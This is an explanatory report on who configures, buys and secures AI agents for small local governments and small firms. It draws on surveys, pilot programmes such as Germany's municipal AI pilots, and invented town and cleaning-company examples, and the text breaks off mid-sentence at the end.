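# AI agents in small local governments and small firms: who sets them up, how they are secured and bought, and which rules apply

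## What an AI agent is and who stands between the model and its user

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information, such as an email or a question typed into a website, and acts on it through other software. It might send a reply, change a record or book an appointment. The agent relies on an AI model, a trained system that produces text or decisions about what to do next. A few large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make the leading models, but they rarely set up the agents that residents and customers come across. A software supplier, a local IT contractor or an employee with other duties usually does this work.

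Small local governments (municipalities, councils and special districts with few or no IT specialists) and small firms (businesses with fewer than 50 staff) depend heavily on this arrangement because they often have nobody in-house who could check the contractor's work. In Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own*, Alton Henley, a business dean at a Maryland college, gives the example of a rural Indiana town of 1,200 people. Its clerk-treasurer runs payroll, utility billing and building permits, takes council minutes, and is in practice also the technology officer. Henley's piece is a commentary on AI in general rather than agents.

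### How an agent works

No EU law defines "AI agent". The European Commission acknowledges in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a help page on the EU's main AI law, that people use the term inconsistently. It sees broad agreement, however, that an agent must be able to receive and process input from its surroundings and take actions based on it.

A hypothetical town of 8,000 people has no IT department. An agent on its website answers residents' questions and files repair requests with the public works crew. An outside company that serves 60 towns set up the agent.

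A resident tells a town's AI agent that the streetlight outside 14 Mill Lane is out. The software around the model combines the town's standing instructions, the resident's message, and a list of tools with short descriptions into one long text, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply for the resident or a request to use a tool, in a fixed format: create a repair request, type streetlight, address 14 Mill Lane. The model cannot access or change the town's records by itself. If the settings allow the request, the software passes it to the repair system, adds the result (a ticket number, say) to the text, and sends the extended text back to the model. The model then writes a reply giving the resident the ticket number. A longer task may repeat this loop dozens of times. Programmers call the tool request a "function call", which is also the Commission's example of an agent's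 action.

So the reach of an agent depends on the tools that somebody connected to it, at least as much as on the model inside.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a stricter test than the Commission's to decide which products to list in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. A product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool uses without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer and choose among tools for doing so, and adapt to new tasks. They also excluded products built for a single field. Thirty products met these criteria. The invented town's agent would pass the Commission's test but would be too narrow for the Index, and the same is probably true of much of what suppliers sell to small governments.

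### Agents that act and chatbots that only answer

Without the tool that creates repair requests, the town would have only a chatbot, which can explain how to report a broken streetlight but leaves the resident to make the report. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. If the town's chatbot gives the wrong bin day, a resident puts the bin out on the wrong morning. An agent that can close repair tickets could close one by mistake and leave a street dark with no open ticket for the repair.

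Suppliers blur this line. Microsoft's *How AI and intelligent agents are transforming local government* (2025), a post by a manager whose team sells to British councils, describes three council systems as agents:

- One helps contact centre staff by answering questions from a 700-page housing repairs manual.
- One pulls the key details out of purchase orders, checks them against policy and recommends whether to pay. Staff make the final decision.
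- One is a group of agents that drafts support plans for children with special educational needs. Separate agents fetch case data, scan policy and suggest services, and a central one compiles a first draft for the case worker.

The repairs tool is a chatbot for employees, and the purchasing tool gives advice. The drafting system comes closer to acting, since it fetches data from elsewhere, but it produces a document for somebody to read. The post's closest example of independent action is a portal at Basildon Council in Essex that handles missed-bin reports automatically, though Microsoft doesn't call it an agent.

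Leaving final decisions to staff may well be the right design, but a council that pays for "an agent" may be getting a good search tool. It needs to know which it has bought before it can judge the risk.

Inflated claims of this sort are called agent washing. In *Agent Washing*, the securities lawyers Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel warn companies about overstating what their agents do, though they are concerned with claims made to investors rather than to towns buying agents. The trade outlet PYMNTS, in *How to Recognize ‘Agent Washing’ Before AI Leaves You out to Dry*, calls the practice widespread and says vendors pass off basic automation as agents. According to AppStudio's *Agentwashing*, the research firm Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to offer agentic AI really did. AppStudio is itself a software vendor, and the estimate is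 a year and a half old and covers vendors of every kind.

The evidence on councils in particular consists of a few examples like Microsoft's and surveys of AI in general. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils in England and Wales, surveyed its members in late 2024, and 91% of those that responded were using or exploring AI. The uses included public-facing chatbots, assistants for caseworkers and image recognition. Most of these answer questions or assist staff. Suppliers have had two years since then to add tools that take actions, so the share of real agents is probably higher now, but it's hard to say by how much.

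### The chain from model to resident

Between the company that trains a model and the resident who types a message there are usually two or three other parties.

The next layer after the model developer is the agent platform, a product such as Microsoft Copilot Studio in which customers or contractors build and run agents, often by filling in forms instead of writing code. Thirteen of the 30 products in the Index are business platforms of this sort. The builder typically lays out a workflow in which some of the steps run on a model.

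Before a town can use a platform, somebody has to decide what instructions the agent gets, which documents it draws on, what it has permission to do, which tools it has, who may use it, which actions need a person's approval, and what is logged. These choices are the agent's configuration. Part of the configuration is the connector, a link that lets an agent read or change another system, such as a mailbox or a permit database.

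An integrator is an outside firm or a shared public body that sets up other makers' software for a customer. Microsoft mentions two firms that work between it and the councils. Advania was Microsoft's partner for an event where a council presented its AI work, and HSO is working with Basildon. Councils sometimes do part of this job for each other. Several of them worked with Microsoft to develop Echo, a tool that records and summarises social workers' conversations, and ten more councils were joining the second phase in April 2025.

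A managed service provider, or MSP, is an integrator that also runs the customer's IT from day to day for a regular fee. It looks after laptops and resets passwords, so it often already holds the administrator accounts when the customer first considers an agent. The company that sold a town its permit or billing software may also add an agent in an update, and the town may then never learn which platform or model the agent runs on.

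What each party can see and change depends on contracts and settings. For the invented town, a typical division would look like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text of each request, if it runs the model on its own computers | The model's behaviour, and how long old versions stay available |
| Agent platform | Instructions, connectors and logs stored on its systems | Features, default settings, prices, the choice of models |
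| Integrator | The full configuration for all 60 towns, and often residents' messages | Instructions, permissions and connectors, for one town or for all of them |
| Town | The repair requests that arrive, and any logs the integrator shares | Whatever its contract and its own login allow; perhaps only whether the agent stays on the website |
| Resident | The conversation | Their own messages |

The integrator is best placed to see how the agent works in practice. If its towns share one set of instructions, a single edit can change the answers in all 60 of them the same evening, whether it fixes a mistake or introduces one. The town is accountable to residents for the result but may need to phone the integrator to find out what the agent did. Residents have the least access, but the text they type goes to the model alongside the town's instructions.

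Integrators, too, receive little information from the companies above them in the supply chain. Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information on their 30 agents and found none for 135 of 240 entries. Most of the agents do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI, so a resident may not know unless the integrator or the town adds a notice. These findings are about agents and come from university researchers, not a vendor. But the researchers relied on public documents and emails with developers and ran no tests. They also chose prominent products, mostly from large companies, so a small supplier's documentation could be better or worse.

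Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Two towns with different integrators and platforms may therefore well be using the same model.

The EU's AI Act sorts these parties by legal role, as "providers" and "deployers", and those labels do not map neatly onto the chain.

Sometimes the chain is shorter, as in a second invented example, a cleaning company of 12 people with an agent that reads its mail. An MSP may have set the agent up, or somebody in the office may have switched it on in a product the company already paid for. At first it handles appointment changes, complaints and invoices. Then the company advertises for cleaners, the applications arrive in the same mailbox, and somebody adds an instruction to sort the applicants into promising and unpromising. That one line of configuration turns a mail assistant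 into a hiring tool, which the AI Act treats far more strictly, even though the model, the platform and the mailbox connector haven't changed. Nobody further up the chain has to approve the change, and they may not notice it.

### How many small organisations there are

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI agents in organisations like these two. The organisations are easier to count, and they are the norm.

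The US Census Bureau counted 91,438 local governments in 2025 (Silva and Wintemute, 2026, *Government Organization Summary Report*). They include 19,489 municipalities, 16,184 townships, 3,031 counties and 12,535 independent school districts. The largest group is the 40,199 special districts, which provide particular services such as water, fire protection or libraries.

How many of the municipalities are small? Henley's Route Fifty article gives two answers. The headline has 16,000 towns, and the text repeats "more than 16,000" with fewer than 5,000 people. Further down, Henley counts more than 10,000 towns under 1,000 people and another 4,000 between 1,000 and 5,000, out of roughly 19,500, which makes about 14,000. The lower total is the right one. Adding up the regional figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026)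 gives 14,624 places with fewer than 5,000 people, or 75% of 19,483. (Those figures are for "incorporated places", which in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Information Collection* correspond generally to municipal governments. Hence the near-identical totals.)

Henley's figure for the smallest towns looks slightly high. Dilemma X's *Fastest growing and Largest U.S. cities in 2017* (2018), a blog post that appears to reproduce a Census release, reports that "nearly 50 percent" of about 19,500 places had fewer than 1,000 people, or a little under 9,750 places. The percentages in the U.S. Census Bureau's *America a Nation of Small Towns* (2020) imply that about 6,200 places had fewer than 500.

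Although small towns make up most of America's municipal governments, they serve a minority of its people. In 2019, about 207 million Americans lived in incorporated places, 128 million of them in the 780 cities with 50,000 or more residents. The other 79 million, roughly a quarter of the country's population, lived in smaller places.

Businesses are even more likely to be small. The EU had 34 million enterprises in 2024, according to Eurostat's *3.5 million new businesses opened in 2024 in the EU* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Large firms drive nearly half of EU’s €10.9 trillion in value added* (2026), using Eurostat data, reports that 99% of them had fewer than 50 people. Those firms employed 48% of the workforce and produced 35% of the value added. The count excludes farming and public administration.

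Both invented examples are fairly large for their kind. A town of 8,000 would be bigger than three quarters of American municipalities, and would be in a group of 4,049 places with between 5,000 and 49,999 people. Eurostat's *Structural business statistics overview* (2025) classes firms with fewer than 10 people as "micro" and those with 10 to 49 as "small", so the cleaning company, with 12, is small. Dividing the 2024 workforce of EU businesses with fewer than 50 people by the number of those businesses gives an average of between two and three people, which makes the cleaning company about five times the average size.

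## Who configures agents in small local governments

A small local government can get an AI agent in five ways, and a different party configures it in each case. A supplier may add an agent to software the government already uses, an integrator may build one, an employee may build one on a platform, a shared public IT body may run one for many members, or staff may use a consumer tool without asking anyone.

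Most of the research covers AI in general rather than agents, and most of the councils studied are far bigger than a town of 8,000. A set of German pilot projects from 2026 tested agents, but no villages took part.

### A supplier adds it to software already in use

A town may acquire AI without making any decision. For *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) used public research funding to review 101 published case studies from UK local government and interview 35 people from 22 organisations. One council officer worried about "AI arriving without us making a decision", through upgrades that a council could hardly refuse. The officer was describing a fear about the future, not an incident.

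Microsoft Copilot is the best-documented case of AI reaching councils through existing software. Of the 101 case studies, 62 name a product, and 14 name Copilot, more than any other. Interviewees said it was an easy add-on because most councils already used Microsoft's software for documents and meetings. Microsoft decides what Copilot can do and how it behaves by default. The council decides whether to pay for it and who gets a licence, which gives it more say than the officer feared it would have. Councils mostly use Copilot to take notes and draft text, so much of this use is assistance rather than the work of agents.

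Councils may not know when a supplier has added AI. The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) reports a survey answered by senior IT staff at 104 English councils. Only 27% required suppliers to declare AI used in delivering goods or services, while 22% discussed it informally, 26% had no such requirement and 25% didn't know. Of the 50 councils that asked, formally or informally, 12 could not estimate how many of their contracts involved AI. Among councils buying AI tools, 61% saw understanding how AI is embedded in a product as a moderate or great barrier.

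A council has little influence over an AI feature once it is in a supplier's software. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people involved with AI in UK public services. One said that councils could send suppliers feedback but had no guarantee of a timely response. Another complained that the few specialist suppliers wanted to add their own AI and charge for it.

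### An integrator builds it

Between March and May 2026, Germany's digital ministry (the BMDS) ran 20 pilots that paired 19 municipalities with nine start-ups. The ministry's own report on the programme, *Deutschland kann KI* ("Germany can do AI"), is promotional in tone, but it is the most direct evidence on agents in local government.

The ministry sorted the nine products into three levels:

- Two are reactive assistants, which turn recordings into minutes.
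- Four are guided agents, which plan their own intermediate steps within fixed limits.
- Three are "highly autonomous" systems, which use tools to read and change data and try another way when a step fails.

These labels describe the products better than they describe the pilots. Celonis, one of the three products labelled highly autonomous, gave Nuremberg's tax office a dashboard of its debt collection process. A pilot in Munich used it to work on summaries of immigration files.

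In the Borken pilot, in a county in western Germany, the start-up Deepset built a system to process applications to the county from residents who can't afford long-term care. A single application can run to 75 pages. The system split each one into separate documents, named and classified them, and then extracted the financial details for a check on the applicant's assets. The AI cost about one dollar per application. Accuracy was 76.7% on the sorting and 60% on the asset check, against a target of more than 90%, but total processing time still fell by 20%.

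The agreement for the pilots made the municipality of Borken the operator and gave it formal final responsibility for how the system used data, although another organisation had built the software. Staff made the final decision in every pilot.

Municipalities influenced the set-up mainly through requirements and vetoes, so a local data protection officer or benefits clerk could change what a company's tool did. Another start-up, Myo, built a tool to guide people through the same kind of care application in several places. Some municipalities let it use an external cloud storage service, but others refused on data protection grounds, and documents there went by PDF and post. Myo also had to add fields that only some municipalities required, such as one for the care home contract.

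In 65% of the pilots, first use came within four weeks of the order. Tools that needed no link to existing systems were the quickest, while those that handled a whole process, such as care applications, took four to twelve weeks. The specialist software often had no suitable interface, so staff exported PDFs or moved files through shared folders.

Integrators' estimates are more optimistic. In *KI-Agenten in der Verwaltung*, a talk to public officials in the state of Brandenburg, Gierse (2026) estimated that a first working agent takes three to five days to set up, and one that sorts incoming email takes two to three weeks. Gierse runs Noavia, a Berlin firm that builds such agents. The shorter times may partly reflect a real difference in the work, because Noavia's agents run alongside the specialist software and do not connect to it.

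The German pilots were unusually well supported. The ministry chose them from almost 600 submissions and favoured municipalities and start-ups that already worked together. An ordinary small town is more likely to learn about an integrator from a sales brochure. Citibot, a US company, offers local governments a "Fully Managed" assistant with the town's branding and reports on what residents ask. It claims more than 200 government customers. A busy clerk may find this service attractive, but it leaves most of the configuration to the company.

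### An employee builds it on a platform

Covington, Kentucky, has a website chatbot called Clive. The City of Covington's *Clive’s newest role* (2024) traces it to two employees. Susan Smith, who works on attracting businesses, heard at a conference that few economic development websites used chatbots. Todd Sink, the analytics manager, was already testing one.

Sink built Clive on Chatbase, a platform where customers upload documents, adjust a chatbot's behaviour and appearance, and place it on their website. At launch, Clive ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sink customised the software, gave it a personality and supplied its sources, which included 174 web links and more than 17 PDF files. The chatbot became an alien partly because Smith wanted users to understand that they weren't talking to a person. The city's attorneys looked at other governments' disclaimers and wrote one for Covington. In its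 *Legal Disclaimer*, the city accepts no liability for what people do based on Clive's answers and encourages them to verify anything critical.

According to Government Technology's *LLM on a Budget*, the basic plan cost less than $200 a year at the launch in November 2024. That subscription price does not include the hours that Sink, Smith, the attorneys and an executive assistant who made the graphics worked on the project, or the time Sink spent reading the chat logs every day. The price may have changed since, because the City of Covington (2025) extended Clive from the economic development pages to the whole website in December 2025.

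Clive points people to the right page for paying a bill or reporting a problem, but takes no actions itself. Covington is therefore good evidence that an employee can set up a chatbot cheaply, but little evidence of what an agent with access to the city's systems would cost.

Covington also has more staff than most small towns. The city had its own attorneys and an analytics manager with a doctorate, while the Indiana clerk-treasurer from the Route Fifty article has neither. Sink told Government Technology that a job like this doesn't need a dedicated data scientist, which is probably true. The City of Covington (2025) has also written an AI policy that applies to every department, elected officials and outside parties with access to city systems, which would include an integrator.

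Maintaining an agent matters as much as setting it up. In Athens, Ohio, the city's chatbot, Benny, updated its information only once a week. When people feared a shooting, one user asked whether the university campus was in lockdown, and Benny could not answer. Neither the city's website nor the chatbot mentioned the weekly schedule, the Athens County Independent reported in *Athens chatbot helps some users, frustrates others*.

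Even a home-made chatbot runs on other companies' products. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 uses of AI in American government, ten of them municipal. None of the ten municipal systems was developed entirely in-house. The local governments bought finished products, worked with universities or nonprofits, or made limited changes to cloud services. These cases were hand-picked, covered AI in general, and included Seattle and Kansas City. If cities of that size don't build complex systems alone, a small town is very unlikely to.

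The English survey may be consistent with this, even though 27% of the councils that were using or exploring AI said they were developing tools in-house. Their examples included chatbots, and a council could reasonably count something like Clive as its own development. In addition, 68% were paying external suppliers for AI or were procuring it.

### A shared public IT body runs it for many members

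Many German municipalities get their IT from a public provider that serves a whole region. Dataport, one such provider in northern Germany, runs an AI assistant called LLMoin. According to Gierse, LLMoin had more than 80,000 users in five states by March 2026, when Grünheide became the first municipality in Brandenburg to join.

Dataport makes most of the technical decisions. In March 2026, LLMoin ran on two OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft servers in Europe, and Dataport could replace these models with others. Users choose which documents to upload and the tone and length of the text. Grünheide probably decided only whether to join and which staff could use LLMoin.

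LLMoin is not an agent either. It can't send email, set deadlines or start a process, and it accepts at most ten files at a time. Gierse, the source for these limits, sells agents to overcome them, but the claims are specific enough to check.

Other German providers have similar offers. According to Vitako (2026), the association of municipal IT providers, regio iT offers municipalities a shared AI platform called davinKI. Another provider, ekom21, offers municipalities in the state of Hesse a platform that uses AI to improve their work processes, and Vitako (2026) advertises that they can use it without running their own tender.

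In England, the national government does some of this work. It set up GDS Local, a digital team for local government, in November 2025, and has developed tools such as Minute, which speeds up administrative work. Councils also share tools directly. Somerset gave other councils the code for a tool it had built to summarise plans for children with special educational needs. The people Fenning interviewed disagreed on the best approach, but they generally supported having a central team maintain such tools, so that the council that built one would not have to support it for the others.

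The argument for sharing is that it would save small governments from repeating the same work. In the German pilots, municipalities carried out separate data protection checks on the same product for the same purpose. The BMDS wants one municipality's check to count for the others. It also plans a software assistant that would shorten the preliminary check, which now takes three to five days, to 15 to 30 minutes. The assistant doesn't exist yet, and the shorter time is a target.

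Shared providers are also well placed to solve the interface problem. The ministry wants to work with them on opening up the specialist software that agents need to reach, which is far more practical than asking each of Germany's 11,000 municipalities to do it. Some municipalities may depend entirely on an external or shared IT provider and could hardly connect an agent without its help. DigitalService, the federal government's digital unit, listed such dependence as a possible answer in a questionnaire about agents.

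However, the Myo pilots showed that forms and data protection rulings for the same benefit can differ between nearby towns, so one configuration may not fit every member. A shared body can also spread a mistake to all its members at once, as a private integrator can.

Supplying a tool doesn't ensure that people will use it. Seven municipalities tried software from the start-up summ ai that draws diagrams of how an office carries out its work. It needed no connection to other systems and worked everywhere without technical problems. Flensburg produced 264 diagrams, Nettetal 12 and the county of Elbe-Elster 8. The ministry attributes the difference to how well each local organisation supported the work. A regional provider can't easily supply that support from outside.

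The strongest advocates of pooling have a stake in the outcome. Vitako's *Zukunftsbild für kommunale IT-Dienstleister* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for pooling to become the binding norm, which would bring Vitako's members more work. *Trendreport Digitaler Staat 2026* (2026), by the BMDS and the German consultancy Prognos, also calls public IT providers indispensable, but Prognos counts the number of providers among the problems. A shared body still seems the most realistic way for a very small municipality to get a properly maintained tool, as long as somebody local has time to work with it.

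### Staff use a consumer tool without approval

ChatGPT is free and works in any browser. In Route Fifty, Henley writes that small-town employees already use it to draft letters and summarise documents, often without guidance or a policy. This sounds plausible, but Henley doesn't say how many employees do this.

The interviews for *Fault Lines* give more detail, though from larger organisations. Lyu and colleagues interviewed practitioners, policymakers and technical specialists between June and August 2025, recruiting them through professional contacts and recommendations. Several interviewees described council staff using ChatGPT "secretly" or unsafely, including by pasting in sensitive case notes. Fenning also heard of individual staff uploading clients' personal data without authorisation.

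One participant in *Fault Lines* spoke of "significantly over a thousand users a month" in council traffic to ChatGPT. The participant was describing an increase, so the figure could be the total or the growth. Network traffic also shows only that people opened the site, not what they typed or whether they had permission.

It is often unclear whether council staff may use AI tools. In the Local Government Association's survey, 38% of councils allowed them on work devices, 31% allowed them depending on the needs of the service, 2% banned them, and 28% had no policy. An employee who used ChatGPT in a council without a policy broke no AI rule but had no approval either, and data protection law still applied to whatever they pasted in.

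Participants in *Fault Lines* who worked on special educational needs thought that caution about AI tools could make matters worse, because staff who wait too long for a safe official tool find their own workarounds. Another participant described an AI policy that was full of jargon and kept where nobody would find it. If councils banned these tools by blocking their websites, staff could not reach them on work devices, but they could still use their phones, and the backlog that led them to the tools would remain. An approved tool with a short list of what staff may enter looks more promising, though neither study measured whether it works.

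An employee who uses a personal account makes all the decisions that an integrator or IT department would otherwise make, usually by keeping the default settings. The employer has no administrator access and no logs. Most of these reports describe people pasting text into a chatbot, which is already risky. If an employee linked a personal account to a work mailbox, it could become an agent that nobody else in the organization knew about.

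### Staff, skills and money

The software can be the cheap part. Clive cost under $200 a year and Borken's system about a dollar per application. One officer told Fenning that smaller councils could never afford what the officer's own council had built, less because of the running cost than because of "the time and effort and expertise". Licences become expensive when a council wants them for everyone, and another officer said an organisation of a thousand people could not give each person one.

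The English survey had similar results. Councils most often named lack of funding as a barrier to using AI (62%), followed by lack of staff capabilities (56%) and staff capacity (52%). While 59% said their technology was very or fairly ready for AI, only 21% said the same of their workforce.

About 30% of the answers behind these figures date from early 2024. The association invited the 74 councils from its survey at that time to update their answers, and 58% did. It carried over the other 31 or so sets of answers unchanged and added 30 new councils. Fenning was still using this survey as the latest in April 2026.

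The published results also show that 95% of responding councils, not 91%, were using or exploring AI. Lyu and colleagues at one point write that 95% of local *staff* were using AI, which the survey does not show.

Local governments have few digital specialists. A participant in *Fault Lines* cited a 2025 government review in which 2% of the local public sector workforce had a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the UK public sector. At that rate, a council with 50 employees would have one such person. Councils that want to hire more compete with companies that pay better, and council funding per resident fell by 18% in real terms between 2010/11 and 2024/25.

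Time may be the tightest limit. One officer told Fenning about a project with an outside partner that took seven months but needed only about three days of work, and blamed the security requirements. Another described fitting the data protection paperwork around a day job. In Germany, five of the nine start-ups said lack of staff time was the main thing slowing their pilots. The shortage of staff time affects every route, since even a town that buys a finished agent needs somebody to explain how the office works, test the answers and notice when they go out of date.

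England is merging many of its councils into larger ones, and Fenning thinks this could give more councils enough specialists to lead on AI. The mergers won't help places that stay small.

### Why surveys miss the smallest places

The International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, surveyed American local governments about AI in 2024 and received 635 responses. According to Henley's article, only 12 of these (2%) came from municipalities with fewer than 5,000 people. Three quarters of American municipalities are that small.

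Of those 12 towns, 11 (92%) said they were using AI and 10 (83%) called it a priority. One different answer would move either figure by eight percentage points. Henley puts the margin of error at more than 27 points, and that understates the uncertainty because it assumes a random sample. These towns were ICMA members with a professional manager who had time to fill in a questionnaire about new technology. Many small towns have no manager and don't belong to ICMA, and some have no official email system through which a survey could reach them.

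The English survey has a similar weakness. District councils, the lower tier in areas with two levels of local government, had the lowest response rate of any type (24%, compared with 47% for metropolitan districts). The survey did not include parish and town councils, which are closer in size to a small American town.

Case studies and pilots skew the evidence further. Fenning relied on published cases, and most of the interviews were with relatively advanced councils. The German municipalities had to apply to take part. A town with one overworked clerk is unlikely to appear in any of these studies, whether it has no AI or a supplier recently switched some on.

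Henley proposes a national study that would sample from the Census Bureau's full list of governments and contact them by other means as well as email. The study would take nine months and cost an estimated $200,000.

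## Who configures agents in small firms

Official statistics don't show how many small firms have an AI agent or who set it up. Statistics offices ask businesses about AI of any kind, so a florist who uses ChatGPT to write a slogan counts the same as one whose agent takes orders. More detailed surveys suggest that most small firms adopt AI without an outside expert in charge, often by using a ready-made product. Firms that pay for help turn to an industry that is keen to sell agents but, by its own account, only partly ready to set them up.

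### AI use by firm size

The share of American businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Use rose over those months in firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly in smaller ones. The Bureau counts a firm as using AI if it did so in any business function in the previous two weeks.

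In Europe the differences by size are wider. The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. The EU figures exclude firms with fewer than ten people, which make up most firms. *Companies using AI above all for marketing or sales*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, covers firms with as few as two people. The table compares its provisional 2025 figures with those from Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, and with figures for OECD economies from the ICSB, an international small-business association.

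| Share of firms using any AI, 2025 | 2 to 9 staff | 10 to 49 | 50 to 249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (CBS) | 14% | 27% | 45% | 66% |
| Ireland (CSO) | no figure | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% |
| OECD economies (ICSB) | no figure | 17.5% | 29.5% | 52.1% |

The share of small firms using AI in OECD economies more than doubled in two years, from 7% to 17.5%. The share of large firms rose by more percentage points, so the gap grew from 23 points to 35. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026) suggests that larger firms use AI more because of cost, complexity and economies of scale, and adds that smaller firms lack expertise.

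In 2025, 6.2% of Irish businesses used AI for "automating workflows or assisting in decision making". This is the closest thing to an official figure on agents, but the category includes both software that acts and software that only advises.

*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports on an OECD survey of 2,018 firms with fewer than 250 staff. Of these firms, 61% used AI, and 3.6% of those users, or about 45 firms, had agents. They mainly used the agents for jobs with several steps, such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns.

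The 3.6% figure is uncertain. The paper gives the same percentage for a differently defined group, firms that use customised AI or agents across most of the business, so one of the two may be an error. The respondents were also customers of online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, and about three quarters of the AI users were in Japan. The survey ended in early 2026, and the share has probably grown since.

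### Most firms start without an expert

In 2021, 53% of the EU firms that used AI had bought ready-to-use commercial software, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). Older figures from Spain's statistics office, INE, show that a firm's own staff had developed the AI in 21.8% of small firms that used it, compared with 33.9% of large ones. The 2021 figure predates ChatGPT, and ready-made products have become far easier to get since then.

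Bianchini and colleagues asked firms that used AI how they had introduced it. Managers led the process in 33% of them, staff in 14% and outside experts in only 3%, while 19% relied on platforms and 30% had no strategy. Experts may still have helped in many of the others, because 29% of all the firms hired consultants or other specialists when they lacked digital skills. In the same situation, 32% searched the internet and 24% asked friends and family.

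Often the firm itself makes no decision about using AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's survey, which had a response rate of only around 10%. They found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. So in at least 5% of firms, staff used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function.

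### How integrators earn their money

A small firm that wants help setting up agents can go to its managed service provider (MSP), a reseller or a freelance automation builder. Published figures on what they charge for agents are scarce, but how each makes money gives a fair idea of what it will and won't do.

A reseller sells other companies' software licences and keeps part of the price, so it earns more when customers buy more licences and keep renewing them. It therefore has a good reason to switch on the AI features in a product the customer already has, but little incentive to spend time learning how the customer handles complaints.

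Freelance builders link a customer's programs together on an agent platform and typically charge by the hour or the project. Their fee covers learning how the customer works, so the agent may fit the firm well at handover. But if the accounting software changes six months later and the agent stops filing invoices, no one is under contract to notice, and the freelancer may be busy elsewhere.

An MSP collects the same monthly fee whether its technicians spend one hour on a customer or ten, so it wants systems that rarely break. This gives it a reason to maintain an agent, but also to keep the agent simple and give every customer the same one. Suppose an MSP charges the invented cleaning company €1,000 a month for all its IT, and an hour of a technician's time costs the MSP €60. Spending two hours a month reading the agent's replies would use up 12% of the fee, and in most months the customer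 would not notice the difference.

Many integrators mix these models. An MSP might resell the licence, bill the set-up as a project and then add the agent to the monthly fee.

OpenText (2025), a Canadian software company that sells security products through MSPs, asked more than 1,000 MSPs about their priorities for new services. The most common priority was compatibility with the tools they already had (38%), followed by how easily the service would sell alongside their core services (18%) and whether it suited customers in many industries (16%). A mail agent tailored to one cleaning company would do badly on the last two.

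OpenText encourages MSPs to build "scalable, repeatable services" around Microsoft Copilot, which 95% of them said their customers were exploring or adopting. It also tells them that partners can make $6.73 in revenue for every dollar of its products they sell, particularly through long-term management. This is a sales pitch and isn't about agents, but it shows why an integrator may care more about the service contract than about the licence.

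Small firms may be reluctant to pay for that contract. When Bianchini and colleagues asked about obstacles to using digital tools in general, the most common answer (39%) was maintenance costs, including software and technical service fees.

### How well prepared integrators are

OpenText's survey is also the main source on whether MSPs are prepared to deploy AI for customers. It had 1,019 respondents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to *OpenText Survey Shows AI is Driving MSP Growth* (DeCarlo, 2025). Of these, 92% were growing because of interest in AI. But only 46% felt fully prepared to help customers deploy it, according to CRN's *OpenText Survey*, an interview with OpenText vice president Michael DePalma. Business of Tech (2025), a trade outlet for MSPs, reports that they felt particularly unprepared to deploy autonomous agents.

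In 2024, 90% of the MSPs said they were ready for "AI-related security needs". The 2025 survey asked about their readiness to deploy AI tools instead, so the difference probably isn't the steep fall that OpenText presents it as. An MSP that can stop a customer's staff from pasting secrets into ChatGPT may still not know how to build an agent.

Even the 46% is hard to interpret. When DePalma showed the figure to a group of established MSPs, they first asked what "prepared" meant. DePalma told CRN that anyone who runs such a survey is "hoping the data aligns with your road map" and called the readiness gap an opportunity. OpenText helps MSPs sell Copilot and sells them its own security bundles, so it gains if they believe they are behind.

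The answers about what MSPs had already done are more useful. In their own businesses, 67% were using AI for customer support and 66% were using it to sort technical requests. Fewer than half had built or deployed an AI security agent for a small customer, OpenText found, even though a security agent is closer to an MSP's normal work than one that answers a cleaning company's mail.

Other suppliers have similar interests. WatchGuard, which designs its security products for MSPs, surveyed 842 IT and security professionals in April 2026 and used the results to promote the growing role of MSPs. Their organisations had from 2 to 2,499 employees, so many were not small. Pax8, an online marketplace where MSPs buy software to resell, also gains when small firms get their AI through an MSP.

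There is less evidence from companies that don't sell to MSPs. *AI Implementation Is the New Account Control Point*, from the analyst firm Futurum, draws on a survey of resellers and other IT partners of all kinds. It found that 71% sold AI software and 62% sold AI consulting, but fewer than half had an AI business with significant revenue. Training had fallen 14.7 points, to last among the things they wanted from software makers, while help with selling had risen 14.6 points. The partners may already feel well trained, but it seems at least as likely that they need customers more urgently than skills.

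Integrators reported all of this about themselves, and none of these surveys tested an agent that an integrator had built. The answers to OpenText's survey are also more than a year old, so MSPs have had time to gain experience since then.

### From a licence to a working agent

Suppose the cleaning company's MSP proposes the mail agent at the yearly contract review. The owner, tired of answering email in the evenings, likes the idea. The MSP recommends the platform whose licences it already resells. The owner looks at the price, agrees, and makes no further decisions about the agent.

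A technician at the managed service provider (MSP) connects the agent to the company's only mailbox, so the agent can also read payslips and the alarm codes that clients have sent in. The technician copies instructions written for a dental practice and changes "patient" to "client". The office manager sends over a price list and checks a few test replies between phone calls. All other settings stay at the platform's defaults.

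Two weeks later the agent is rescheduling appointments and everyone is pleased with it. Nobody has decided:

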